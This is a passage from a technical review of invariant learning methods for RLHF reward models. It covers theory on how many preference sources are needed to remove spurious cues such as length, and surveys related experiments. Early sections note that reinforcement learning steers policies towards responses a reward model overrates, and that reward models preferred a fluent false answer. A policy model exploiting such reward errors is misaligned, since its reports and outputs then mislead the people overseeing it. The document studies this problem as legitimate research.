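### From past policies to an optimised one

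If past policies serve as environments, an invariance penalty can discourage a reward model from relying on a cue that becomes less reliable with optimisation. For example, the longer response might win 85% of pairs from an early model, 75% from best-of-16 selection and 65% from an RLHF model. The penalty cannot do this for a cue that appears in none of the past policies' responses. Such a cue affects neither the preference loss nor the penalty, so its effect on the score depends on how the network happens to generalise. Saengkyongam and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that every value of the observed variables can occur in every environment.

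Language models formally satisfy this assumption because they give every possible response some probability, but that probability can be too small to matter in practice. Ackermann and colleagues' error bound for the reweighted model grows in proportion to the largest weight. If the new policy picks the best of 16 samples from the old one, it is at most 16 times as likely to write any given response, so no pair's weight exceeds 256. If reinforcement learning instead makes each word of a 200-word response 5% more likely, the whole response becomes about 17,000 times as likely, and a pair of such responses has a weight of about 300 million. The old data then contains almost no examples of what the new policy usually writes.

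Reward models can fail badly on unfamiliar text. Bai and colleagues give an example in which a user asked how US presidential elections work. One answer admitted not knowing. The other, written by Anthropic's researchers, claimed to have searched Google and gave a fluent explanation with the wrong number of electors. The reward models strongly preferred the false answer. Bai and colleagues suggest this may have happened because the reward models had trained only on text from language models.

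They also measured how far optimisation could go before reward models began to disagree. They trained separate reward models on two halves of their data, then trained a language model against one and scored it with the other. The scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used for training gave higher scores. This test probably understates the problem, because both halves contained responses from the same policies and the two reward models could therefore share an error and still agree.

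A reward can stay accurate as the policy changes, at least where answers are clearly right or wrong. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tracked a reward based on a judge model's estimate of whether an answer was correct, while a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on it. Over 100 steps and 25,600 answers, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy. Responses grew longer without earning more reward. IRMv1 aims for calibration across policies, but this run was short, and accuracy was measured against an answer key, which avoided the disagreements found in human preferences.

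HH-RLHF allows a more relevant test, in which a developer could train reward models on the helpfulness data from the first two stages, with and without a penalty, and compare them on replies from the RLHF models. This would still be easier than deployment, because those RLHF models were optimised against Anthropic's reward models, not the one under test. IRM assumes that the environments exist before the predictor is trained, but in RLHF the next response policy depends on the reward model, and reinforcement learning steers that policy towards responses the reward model overrates.

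## How many sources, and how different, invariant learning needs

Two sources can be enough to remove a single cue such as length, if the cue is more reliable in one than in the other. But responses differ in many ways at once, and a model can combine several unreliable cues so that their variations across sources cancel out. More sources are needed to rule out such combinations, and most of the theory on IRM concerns how many.

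### Counting sources against cues

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, studied a simple model in which each example has a label $y$ of +1 or −1 and two kinds of features:

$$z_c \sim N(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim N(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I).$$

The invariant features $z_c$ have the same distribution in every environment. The environmental features $z_e$ also predict the label, but their mean $\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$ change between environments. The learner receives a transformed version of both, with unlimited data from each environment.

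The model suits preference pairs if $y$ records whether the first response won and the features are differences between the two responses. Swapping the responses reverses the label and the sign of every difference, so the means for the two labels are exact opposites, as in the formula. The length entry of $\mu_e$ is then how much longer the preferred response is, on average, in source $e$.

The main theorem for the linear case compares the number of environments $E$ with the number of environmental features $d_e$. If $E > d_e$, then under mild conditions every useful predictor that satisfies IRM's constraint ignores the environmental features. If $E \le d_e$ and the means are linearly independent, some predictor that uses environmental features satisfies the constraint and has a lower training loss than the invariant predictor, so solving IRM exactly would not give the invariant predictor.

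The threshold comes from counting equations. Suppose a model combines the environmental features with weights $p$. The best final weight on this combination is proportional to $p\cdot\mu_e/\sigma_e^2$, so one final layer suits every source if

$$p\cdot\mu_e = c\,\sigma_e^2 \quad \text{for every source } e.$$

The system has $E$ equations and $d_e+1$ unknowns (the $d_e$ weights and the constant $c$). A nonzero solution always exists with $d_e$ sources or fewer, but generally not with $d_e+1$.

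### Three sources and five cues

The table gives made-up average leads of the preferred response on five spurious cues. The leads vary independently around these averages with a standard deviation of 1.

| Source | Length | Formatting | Politeness | Confidence | Links | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

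None of the cues is stable across sources. Length alone, for example, ranks 76% of pairs correctly in source A but only 54% in B and C. But the sum of the five leads averages 1.5 in every source, and a model that uses this sum ranks 75% of pairs correctly in all three. Its best final weight and its loss are the same in every source, so the IRMv1 and V-REx penalties are zero.

Six unknowns and three equations leave three free directions. Two are combinations that carry no information in any source, and the third is the sum. If a quality feature also ranks 75% of pairs correctly everywhere, adding the sum raises training accuracy to 83%, so IRM uses both. In a new source where all five leads reverse, this model does no better than guessing, while quality alone still ranks 75% correctly. A fourth, fifth and sixth source would each remove one free direction, leaving none.

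Rosenfeld and colleagues tested the threshold on simulated data with three invariant and six environmental features. With fewer than six environments, IRM did about as well as pooled training, and both failed when the environmental features reversed. With seven or more, IRM did far better. With exactly six, it occasionally found the invariant predictor, perhaps because the misleading solution is then a single point, which is hard to find. Training was unstable, and without careful tuning of $\lambda$ and the learning rate, IRM often converged to the same solution as pooled training.

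Arjovsky and colleagues' original guarantee was more demanding and would require roughly 11 sources for five cues and one quality feature. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) calls the general requirement for sufficient and diverse training domains impractical.

### Predictors that are invariant only near the training data

Reward models are nonlinear, and Rosenfeld and colleagues have a more pessimistic result for nonlinear models. They draw a ball around each training mean and its mirror image in the space of environmental features. They then construct a predictor that, inside the balls, uses only the invariant features and, outside them, uses all the features, as pooled training would.

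With many features, almost all the training data lies inside the balls. For a radius of $\sqrt{\epsilon d_e}$ standard deviations, the share outside is at most

$$p_\epsilon = \exp\!\big(-d_e \min(\epsilon-1,\ (\epsilon-1)^2)/8\big).$$

With 100 cues and $\epsilon = 2$, this share is about four examples in a million. The IRM penalty shrinks with the square of the share, so the penalty is close to zero. The predictor is practically indistinguishable from the invariant one on the training data.

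Pairs from a new source can fall outside every ball. In the example with 100 cues, nearly every pair would fall outside if every cue's average moved 1.5 standard deviations away from all the training means. The predictor would then behave like the pooled model, and it would be wrong on more than 97% of pairs if the cues reversed strongly enough.

The result also holds for V-REx. Only the small share of data outside the balls can make the predictor's error rate differ between sources, so the variance of the error rates is at most $p_\epsilon^2/4$. In the linear case, V-REx also fails with $d_e$ or fewer sources when the environmental features have the same variance in every source.

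The theorem proves that such a predictor exists, but not that training would find it. A reward model of this kind would ignore length in responses similar to its training data, but rely on length in the unfamiliar responses that RLHF produces.

### The gap between IRM and its practical form

More sources do not always help, because the practical form of IRM checks a weaker condition than the original. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues show this with two binary cues. For a preference-data version, suppose quality agrees with the label in 90% of pairs in each of two sources, while length agrees in 80% of pairs in one and 75% in the other. The table shows predictions on a scale from −1 to 1, where positive values favour the higher-quality response, and losses, calculated as half the squared error.

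| Method | Prediction when cues agree | Prediction when cues disagree | Loss in first source | Loss in second source | Loss when length agrees 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Practical form, full penalty | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

All three predictors follow quality when the cues disagree, so they rank the same pairs correctly. But the practical form depends on length even more than pooled training does, and its confidence in the new source is the least accurate of the three.

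The practical condition requires one average per source to be zero. For any fixed predictor, that average changes linearly with how often length agrees with the label. If it is zero in two sources, it is zero in all of them, so a third source adds no further constraint. Exact IRM instead checks each prediction separately. When the cues disagree, quality is right 69% of the time in the first source and 75% in the second, so exact IRM rejects the last predictor.

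Kamath and colleagues found a similar failure with the logistic loss, which reward models use. The effect was milder in neural networks trained on coloured digits, where IRMv1 did about as well as pooled training. IRMv1 did worse when the network processed shape and colour separately.

Exact IRM can also pick the wrong predictor when several are invariant. In another example from the paper, one predictor has a loss of 0.47 everywhere. A second has a slightly lower loss in the training environments, so IRM selects it, but its loss rises towards 0.50 (no better than guessing) in new ones. The second predictor relies on a feature that predicts the label equally well whenever it is nonzero, but is zero more and more often in the new environments. Formatting could behave like this if it were equally reliable in every source whenever two responses differed in formatting, but responses in the new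 source rarely did.

However, two environments are almost always enough for exact IRM if there are finitely many possible inputs and the environments vary according to a smooth enough formula (an analytic one). This is compatible with the threshold of Rosenfeld and colleagues because finitely many inputs allow only finitely many groupings, so a misleading one is unlikely to look stable by chance. With continuous features, like those inside a language model, a misleading combination can be chosen to look stable across the sources. There is also no reason to think that the difference between crowdworkers and Reddit voters follows a smooth formula.

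### How much data each source needs

Each source has limited data, so even a stable relation will look slightly unstable. Kamath and colleagues changed the error rates of the cues in three environments by at most half a percentage point, and after that, only a predictor that always outputs zero satisfied the strict form of the practical constraint. A source needs about 7,500 pairs to reduce the standard error of a 75% agreement rate to half a point. IRMv1 with a moderate $\lambda$ tolerates such errors better, but it does not enforce the constraint exactly.

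Ahuja and colleagues worked out how many examples are enough when the sources differ only in their inputs:

$$N_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log\frac{2H}{\delta}, \qquad N_{\text{IRM}} = \max\left\{\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log\frac{4H}{\delta},\ \frac{16L'^4}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{2}{\delta}\right\}.$$

Here $H$ is the number of candidate predictors, $\nu$ the acceptable excess loss, $\delta$ the chance of failure and $\epsilon$ the acceptable penalty. $L$ and $L'$ are upper limits on the loss and its slope. With a million candidates and a 5% chance of failure, IRM's first term is 4% larger than the figure for pooled training.

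When a hidden factor links a cue to the label, only IRM can approach the right answer, but under the paper's bound, halving its distance from that answer takes about 16 times as much data. IRM also needs on the order of $n^p$ environments for $n$ input features and a polynomial relation of degree $p$, so 10 features and a quadratic relation would need around 100 environments.

Their experiments with coloured digits fit this pattern. When only the inputs changed, neither IRM nor pooled training was consistently better with anything from 1,000 to 60,000 training images. When a hidden factor linked colour to the label, IRM's test error was 45%, only slightly better than guessing, while pooled training's was 70%.

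### Ways to manage with fewer sources

Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, need far fewer environments, but make stronger assumptions. They assume that the variances and correlations of the spurious features contain a random component in each environment. Their method works in rounds:

1. Take a few environments that the method has not used yet.
2. Keep the largest set of feature directions whose variances and correlations match across those environments.
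3. Repeat with new environments until only as many directions remain as there are invariant features, then train an ordinary classifier on them.

Each round removes at least about half of the remaining spurious directions, so the number of environments needed grows with the logarithm of the number of spurious features. A thousand spurious features would take about ten rounds of a few environments each. Under the same assumptions, Chen and colleagues prove that IRM can fail unless environments outnumber the spurious features. Using fresh environments in each round prevents a misleading combination of features from being tailored to all of them at once.

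In a simulation with three invariant and 32 spurious features, the method had the highest test accuracy with three to 15 environments. A test on digits with an added row of noise used a related method, because matching features without labels would have lost the information needed to recognise the digits.

For preference pairs, the matching step would not need labels, since the products of feature differences are the same whichever response won. But the invariant features must also have the same distribution in every source. If one source compares strong models with weak ones and another compares similar models, the quality gap will vary more in the first, and the method could discard quality as a feature.

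Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, try to create artificial variety instead. IRMv1 averages the slope over a source and then squares it. They square the slope for each example first, which for a preference pair gives

$$J^e = \frac{1}{N_e}\sum_{i=1}^{N_e} m_i^2\,\big(1-\sigma(m_i)\big)^2.$$

Each $J^e$ is an ordinary average over the data, so the method can combine sources with negative weights to imitate a source more extreme than any of them. With two sources and a minimum weight of −1, the penalty is twice the larger $J^e$ minus the smaller. Another version adds the variance of the $J^e$ to their sum.

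They tested both versions on simulated data with two environments and five spurious variables, measuring error as the average squared weight on those variables. As the environments became more alike, the error rose from 0.21 to 0.46 and then 0.69 under IRMv1, and from 0.13 to 0.21 and then 0.56 under the negative-weight version. The negative-weight version had lower error at every level of similarity, but its error with the most similar environments was still higher than IRMv1's at either of the other two levels. On four image datasets, the variance version raised the average accuracy of three IRM methods by 0.7 to 1.5 points.

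Noisy preference labels would make the new penalty harder to use. In the earlier example where quality agrees with the label in 75% of pairs in both sources, the IRMv1 penalty on quality is zero, but $J^e$ is 0.23. A strong penalty would therefore shrink the margins of even a model that relied only on quality.

### How many separate preference sources there are

Liu and colleagues trained on 39 public preference datasets, but many such datasets overlap. The table lists eight well-known public datasets. Six of the counts come from Lin and colleagues. The SHP count is from *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024), and the Stack Exchange count is the number of pairs used in *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of length bias.

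| Dataset | Pairs | Who or what chose | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 115,000 | Crowdworkers | Nectar reuses some of its prompts |
| UltraFeedback | 340,000 | GPT-4 | Nectar reuses some of its prompts and has the same judge |
| Nectar | 365,000 | GPT-4 | Prompts from both datasets above |
| SHP | 385,000 | Reddit voters | Reddit posts |
| WebGPT | 13,000 | Human labellers | Questions from Reddit |
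| Summaries | 92,000 | Human labellers | Mainly Reddit posts |
| Stack Exchange | 100,000 | Website votes | Same kind of label as SHP |
| Chatbot Arena | 22,000 | Website users | Nectar draws on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chats partly from the same website |

UltraFeedback and Nectar also both take prompts from ShareGPT, Evol-Instruct and FLAN, and both include responses written by GPT-4. Other datasets are derived from existing ones. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* lists two processed versions of UltraFeedback as separate datasets, and the RLCD data in *A Long Way to Go* is built from HH-RLHF prompts.

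Counting datasets that share prompts or a prompt website as one reduces the eight in the table to three: the four that Nectar links, the three based on Reddit, and Stack Exchange. PRISM and Community, which have their own users and prompts, bring the total to five. This count is strict because datasets with the same prompts can still have different judges. It also omits some smaller collections. Under the linear theorem, five sources are enough to rule out misleading combinations of at most four cues.

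Preference data probably has more than four spurious features. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) describes HH-RLHF and SHP responses with 50 features each, and Verhoeven and colleagues used 84. Not all of these are spurious, but if 50 were, invariant learning would need at least 51 sources. Splitting SHP into its 18 forums or UltraFeedback by pairs of response models would create more sources, but the SHP groups would share a voting system and the UltraFeedback groups a judge, so they may differ too little to provide much evidence.

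### Measuring how different the sources are

The simplest measure is how often the longer response wins in each source, but published figures usually give average lengths instead. In Dong and colleagues' figures, preferred responses range from 37% shorter than rejected ones in OpenOrca to almost twice as long in SHP. In the data analysed in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), preferred responses average 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of under 2%. The relationship between length and preference therefore probably varies enough between datasets to be useful for invariant learning. Length also affects reward models trained on quite different labels. *A Long Way to Go* found that scores correlated strongly with length on WebGPT, Stack Exchange and RLCD.

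A measure of variety should separate how reliable a cue is from how often responses differ in it. The strength scores from Findeis and colleagues combine the two. Structured formatting scores 0.17 in Chatbot Arena and 0.09 in PRISM, but responses differ in formatting in 71% of Chatbot Arena pairs and only 20% of PRISM pairs. Dividing each score by that share gives 0.24 for Chatbot Arena and 0.45 for PRISM, so when responses differ in formatting, it predicts preferences better in PRISM.

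A check on single cues would miss the mixtures that Rosenfeld and colleagues warn about. A developer could instead look for the strongest combination of cues that is equally predictive in every source. Findeis and colleagues' scores allow a rough calculation for five traits in three human datasets:

| Dataset | Verbosity | Bold and italics | Politeness | Formal language | Structured formatting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
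| MultiPref | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| PRISM | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.09 |

If we treat these scores as average leads with equal and independent noise, the best combination for each dataset alone would correctly rank 68% of pairs in MultiPref, 60% in Chatbot Arena and 64% in PRISM. The best combination that works equally well in all three would correctly rank about 55%. It rewards structure and formal language but penalises bold text and politeness, which looks like an accident of these datasets.

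This suggests that even with three sources, a misleading combination of traits can have little predictive power, although the theorem does not guarantee it. The calculation ignores correlations between traits, such as verbosity and formatting. It also covers only five known traits, and each additional trait gives the model another way to build a stable mixture.

Accuracy across datasets is a broader measure. The table shows the percentage of pairs that Lin and colleagues' 2-billion-parameter reward models ranked correctly.

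| Trained on | Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 74.1 | 54.2 | 66.2 |
| HH-RLHF | 67.4 | 70.4 | 63.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 74.4 | 58.0 | 77.7 |

The model trained on UltraFeedback did as well on Chatbot Arena as the model trained on Chatbot Arena itself, even though GPT-4 judged UltraFeedback and people judged Chatbot Arena. HH-RLHF differed much more from both. The Chatbot Arena model's poor accuracy on UltraFeedback may partly reflect its much smaller training set. IRM needs spurious cues to differ between datasets, but differences in labelling rules undermine it, and these figures don't distinguish the two.

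### From cues in a theorem to features in a language model

The thresholds are based on the number of features in a linear model, but a language model has no fixed list of features. It has thousands of internal features that overlap and change during training. The number that matters for the thresholds might be much smaller. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) finds that a small set of preferences describes human choices across datasets and topics. But that result covers only what people want, and a reward model can also learn accidental patterns from how the data was collected.

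The theorems also describe the worst case. They assume that training finds the predictor with the lowest loss and that the new source can differ from the old ones in any direction. A penalty that removed the three strongest cues and left 50 weak ones would fail the theorems' standard but could still be useful. But the theorems also assume that the truly relevant features predict the label in the same way everywhere, which may not be true of preference sources. More recent theory does not rely on counting features. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* measures complexity with the domain shattering dimension, and *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (2026) addresses the amount of data.

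A developer could test this directly on SHP by training reward models with and without a penalty on two, four, eight and 12 forums, keeping the total number of pairs fixed, and testing them on the remaining forums. In the simulation by Rosenfeld and colleagues, the benefit of IRM appeared abruptly once environments outnumbered the spurious features. A similar jump at eight forums would suggest that only a handful of cues matter. If there were no benefit even with 12, there might be too many cues, or the forums might be too alike.

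## Do invariant reward models beat tuned pooled training?

The question is still open. No published study appears to have trained reward models with IRM, V-REx or gradient matching, using preference datasets as the environments, and compared them with well-tuned pooled training on a dataset left out of training. Several experiments come close, but each lacks at least one part of that comparison.

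An early attempt, *Generalizing Reward Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Preference Learning* (Jia, 2024), used meta-learning to train a reward model on several preference distributions. An inner optimisation trains a language model with the current reward model, and an outer one adjusts the reward model so that the resulting language model fits human preferences across distributions. The method beat strong baselines on two text generation tasks with 22 held-out distributions. But meta-learning does not require responses and labels to be related in the same way in every distribution. The method also optimises a new policy for each test distribution, so the results reflect this adaptation as well as the quality of the reward model.

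### Staying close to the pretrained features

In the closest recent experiment on preference data, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on one dataset and tested them on others. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* studies weak-to-strong training, in which a small model labels the training data for a larger one. They split each dataset in half, trained a small reward model on the real labels in one half and used it to label the other half. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on those weak labels.

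Three of their datasets concern helpfulness (the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer3) and three concern harmlessness (the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). They tested each model on the other two datasets of the same kind. With Llama and Qwen versions of every model, this gave 24 transfers.

Their method, representation anchoring, penalises changes to the model's internal features. For a response of $T$ tokens, it adds

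$$\lambda\,\frac{1}{dT}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\lVert h_t-h_t^{0}\big\rVert^2,$$

where $h_t$ is the last layer's hidden state at token $t$, $h_t^0$ is the same state in a frozen copy of the pretrained model, and $d$ is the number of components in each state. The penalty covers both responses in a pair.

Anchoring was best or tied in 41 of 60 comparisons with three other ways of learning from weak labels, but this count overstates how well it transferred. Twelve of the comparisons used the training dataset's own test set. The other 48 count each of 24 transfers twice, once by plain accuracy and once with a deduction for methods that fell below the weak model on the training dataset. Anchoring never incurred that deduction. By plain accuracy, it came first in 11 of the 24 transfers.

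On unseen datasets, anchored models' pairwise accuracy was on average 0.9 percentage points higher than that of ordinarily trained models using the same weak labels. The gain averaged 4.9 points for Llama models trained on HelpSteer3, the setting Le and colleagues used to choose $\lambda$, and 0.6 points over the other 22 transfers. Each result is an average of three seeds. Only ten of the 24 differences exceed 1.3 points in either direction, roughly twice the largest standard error implied by the variation between seeds, and three of those ten favour ordinary training.

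One transfer stayed negative even with anchoring. A Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3 ranked 56.8% of HH-RLHF's helpfulness pairs correctly, compared with 59.4% for the small model that had supplied its labels. Changing the penalty strength or the anchored layer did not fix this. The larger model reached only 58.4% even with real HelpSteer3 labels, so weak labels were not the main cause.

The same study gives a rough idea of how much an invariance method could gain. Models trained on real labels from one dataset were, on average, 5.2 points less accurate at ranking pairs from another dataset than models trained on that other dataset. For anchored models the gap was 5.45 points, so anchoring had removed most of the extra loss caused by weak labels but not the loss from changing datasets. An invariance method would need to reduce the 5.2-point gap, and part of that gap may be impossible to remove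 because labellers reward different things.

Le and colleagues also checked whether simpler restrictions on training would work as well. The table shows the percentage-point gains over the weak model for Llama models trained on HelpSteer3.

| Method | HelpSteer3 | HH-RLHF, helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.71 | 1.46 | 4.80 |
| Fewer trainable parameters | 1.49 | 2.86 | 6.14 |
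| Moving the weights part of the way back | 1.38 | 4.12 | 5.32 |
| Early stopping | 2.47 | 3.80 | 6.26 |
| Penalty on changes to the parameters | 2.69 | 4.16 | 9.03 |
| Representation anchoring | 3.57 | 8.19 | 7.93 |

Averaged over the two unseen datasets, penalising parameter changes gave about 70% of anchoring's advantage over ordinary training, and early stopping gave nearly 40%. All of these methods train on a single source, so they cannot learn what is stable across sources, and their gains come from regularisation. A penalty that needs several labelled sources should have to outperform these methods.

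Anchoring also helped the models choose the best of four UltraFeedback responses, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. It raised the success rate from 45.2% to 48.9% for the model trained on HelpSteer3 and from 44.2% to 45.2% for the one trained on HH-RLHF.

### Aligning a labelled source with unlabelled text

DIAL, Wu and Choudhury's method, compares two domains during training but has preference labels for only one. It trains the language model to reduce the distance between the features of source and target text.

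Two of their four tests use three SHP forums, on legal advice, science questions and simple explanations. In one, the source is English and the target is a machine translation into Korean, Thai or Chinese. In the other, the source is posts that a language model rewrote in formal English, and the target is the original Reddit text. A third test uses only ten labelled pairs from a Chinese safety dataset, plus about 130,000 unlabelled examples. The table gives the average percentage of target pairs ranked correctly by reward models built on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, with three seeds each for the SHP tests.

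| Training | English to other languages | Formal to original text | Ten pairs to full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source labels only | 62 | 67 | 84 |
| Plus a text-generation loss on the source | 61 | 65 | 75 |
| Plus next-word prediction on the target | 62 | 65 | 73 |
| DIAL | 66 | 70 | 92 |
| Target labels only | 66 | 73 | 100 |

In the fourth test, the source data was short fragments of student essays and the target was whole essays. DIAL's scores had a rank correlation of 0.556 with human grades, compared with 0.508 for a model trained on source labels alone. But training with the text-generation loss, which uses no target text, gave 0.562.

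DIAL needs access to the target domain, whereas IRM is meant to work without it. However, the next-word baseline also trains on target text and gains nothing, so access alone does not explain the improvement. Aligning the features seems to help, at least when the source and target domains share a labelling rule.

The SHP tests guarantee a shared rule, because translating or rewriting a pair leaves its label unchanged. Wu and Choudhury's error bound makes the same assumption. It states that

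$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} \le \epsilon_{\text{source}} + \tfrac{K}{2}\,W_1,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the average probability that the reward model gives to the wrong choice, $K$ limits how quickly its scores can change, and $W_1$ is the distance between source and target text. The proof uses one true reward for both domains. If Reddit voters and GPT-4 would choose differently on the same pair, a model could align SHP with UltraFeedback perfectly and still be wrong about one of them.

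Alignment can also match the wrong items in the source and target. In an example from Wu and Choudhury, the model must pick the odd one out, which is a vegetable among fruits in the source and a fruit among vegetables in the target. The model could learn "not fruit" from the source and then align the target's vegetables with the source's fruits, which would give the right answers for the wrong reason. More varied target data would make this shortcut harder to use.

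DIAL was also tested during reinforcement learning, using prompts that the policy should clearly either answer or refuse. After each round, DIAL aligned the old preference data with the policy's latest responses. The policy improved faster than with a fixed reward model and did better on held-out prompts. This is evidence that adapting to the new policy helps, but a developer could also adapt a reward model trained on pooled data.

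### Penalising shortcuts named in advance

*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) comes closer to the missing test because it trains on about 796,000 pairs from eight datasets, including HH-RLHF, SHP and UltraFeedback. But its kernel method pools the pairs without source labels. The paper uses "invariance" to mean that scores should not depend on a list of shortcuts, such as length or flattery.

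For each response, the method computes several features $\phi_j$, including length, variety of vocabulary, and GPT-4o's ratings of flattery and creativity. Its loss for a pair with margin $m$ is

$$-\log\sigma(m-\lambda_1 K)+\lambda_2\sum_j \mathrm{corr}(r,\phi_j)^2, \qquad K=\sum_j\alpha_j\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert\phi_j(y_1)-\phi_j(y_2)\rVert^2}{\omega_j^2}\right).$$

The weights $\alpha_j$ add up to 1, and $\omega_j$ sets the scale of each feature. The kernel $K$ is close to 1 when the two responses are alike on every listed feature, so the first term favors a larger margin on pairs that the shortcuts cannot explain. Its effect is small because $\lambda_1$ never exceeds 0.1. For a pair with a margin of zero, it raises the size of the loss's slope from 0.5 to at most 0.525.

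The second term penalises correlation between the scores and the features within a batch. A model could reduce this penalty while still scoring the longer response to each prompt higher. Preference pairs constrain only the difference between scores for the same prompt, so the model could lower the scores of all responses to prompts that tend to receive long answers. This could remove the overall correlation with length. Ye and colleagues also include rated helpfulness among the features, although a good reward model should track it.

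On RewardBench, the kernel method's 8-billion-parameter model scored 87.8. A model of the same size, trained with the ordinary loss by the team that assembled the data mixture, scored 84.7. Ye and colleagues list the same four category scores for that model with a total of 83.6, but the four scores average 84.7. GRM, which regularises the hidden states and needs neither source labels nor a list of shortcuts, scored 87.0. The kernel method therefore leads GRM by 0.8 points, without error bars.

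RM-Bench is a better test of whether the method removes shortcuts. The kernel method had the highest average of the models compared, at 71.0 against 70.1 for the next. But when style favoured the worse response, it ranked only 46.9% of pairs correctly, while another 8-billion-parameter model reached 53.0%. The kernel method's scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or flattery across the benchmark, so near-zero correlation with these features does not prevent poor results on such pairs.

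Ye and colleagues used a fixed schedule for both penalty strengths, so the gain does not come from extensive tuning. But the models compared on RM-Bench were trained on different data, and the kernel method had extra information from GPT-4o's ratings. Policies chosen or trained with the kernel method had higher win rates than those produced with the ordinary loss and two other methods for reducing shortcuts. The kernel method never compares data sources, so these results do not show an advantage for invariance across sources.

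### IRM and V-REx on language model features

Karlekar and colleagues include IRM and V-REx among their baselines, but on probes instead of reward models. A probe is a linear classifier trained on a language model's internal features. A reward model's final layer is also linear, so the setup resembles a reward model with a frozen body. The table compares ordinary logistic regression with three methods that use environment labels, with results averaged over 20 seeds. The first column averages seven combinations of task, model and layer from the tests on grammatical number and harmful requests. The other columns cover toxic text about groups of people that were rare in training.

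| Probe | Environment cue reversed | Toxicity, GPT-2 | Toxicity, Ministral-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 26.3 | 61.1 | 72.6 |
| IRM | 25.8 | 55.2 | 74.6 |
| V-REx | 28.8 | 58.1 | 75.6 |
| Group DRO | 24.5 | 56.1 | 75.1 |

None of the three methods was reliably better than logistic regression, even though they had more tuning. Karlekar and colleagues searched 18 settings for logistic regression, 24 for Group DRO, 27 for IRM and 36 for V-REx. They chose among these settings using validation data with the same cue as the training data, which makes it harder to select a penalty that removes the cue.

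The first column is not evidence against IRM, though. In those tasks, 95% of the training examples in one environment were labelled positive, and 95% in the other were labelled negative. A probe that recognised only the environment would be right 95% of the time in both. If its confidence were also 95%, its losses would be equal across environments and their slopes would be zero, so the V-REx and IRMv1 penalties would both be zero. Preference pairs don't allow this shortcut, because a feature that identifies only the source is the same for both responses and cancels out of the margin.

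The toxicity results are more relevant but also hard to interpret. One target group made up 65% of the 356 training examples, and seven others made up 5% each, or about 18 examples, which is too few to estimate a slope or a loss precisely. IRM and V-REx also weighted every group equally in the ordinary loss, so each example from a small group counted 13 times as much as one from the large group, whereas logistic regression weighted all examples equally. The gains on Ministral-3B could therefore come from this reweighting instead of the penalties.

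Karlekar and colleagues also assigned artificial labels to real GPT-2 activations, so that they knew the correct answer. When one direction determined the label in both environments, logistic regression, IRM and V-REx all kept ranking accuracy above 99% after the environment cue was reversed. When the environments had conflicting directions, accuracy fell to 54.1%, 36.3% and 57.7% respectively, while the shared-plus-residual design stayed above 92%. In this simulation, the penalties added almost nothing when the environments shared a labelling rule, and IRM did worse than logistic regression when the rules differed.

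### Choosing sources and settings for a fair test

A fair test needs at least four sources whose labellers had roughly the same task: two for training, one for choosing the settings, and one for testing. SHP, UltraFeedback, PRISM, Community and the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF would provide five sources with little overlap in their prompts. Each should serve as the test source in turn.

The researchers should leave out a second source and choose settings by accuracy on it, without looking at labels from the test source. In DomainBed, IRM's advantage on Coloured MNIST depended on tuning with the test domain. If a model is trained without SHP and PRISM, the researchers can use its accuracy on PRISM to choose settings for the SHP test, and its accuracy on SHP to choose settings for the PRISM test. With five sources, each setting therefore needs ten training runs instead of 20.

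The sources must also differ in how reliable their spurious cues are, and the reliability of length may vary less than average response lengths suggest. According to Le and colleagues, the preferred response is longer in 59% of HH-RLHF's helpfulness pairs and in 56% of pairs in both HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback. A model that relied only on length would have an IRMv1 or V-REx penalty of about 0.000016 across these three datasets, nearly 500 times smaller than in the earlier worked example. In the three harmlessness datasets, the longer response is preferred in 43%, 38% and 34% of pairs. Pooling all six datasets with equal weight would nearly cancel the length cue without a penalty.

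The test should include a planted cue. Researchers could add a stock phrase to one response in each pair, placing it in the preferred response in 90% of pairs in one source, 80% in another and 10% in the test source. If a penalty cannot remove reliance on this phrase, its failure to improve results on the natural cues may only mean that the method was badly implemented or tuned.

### What to compare with the penalty

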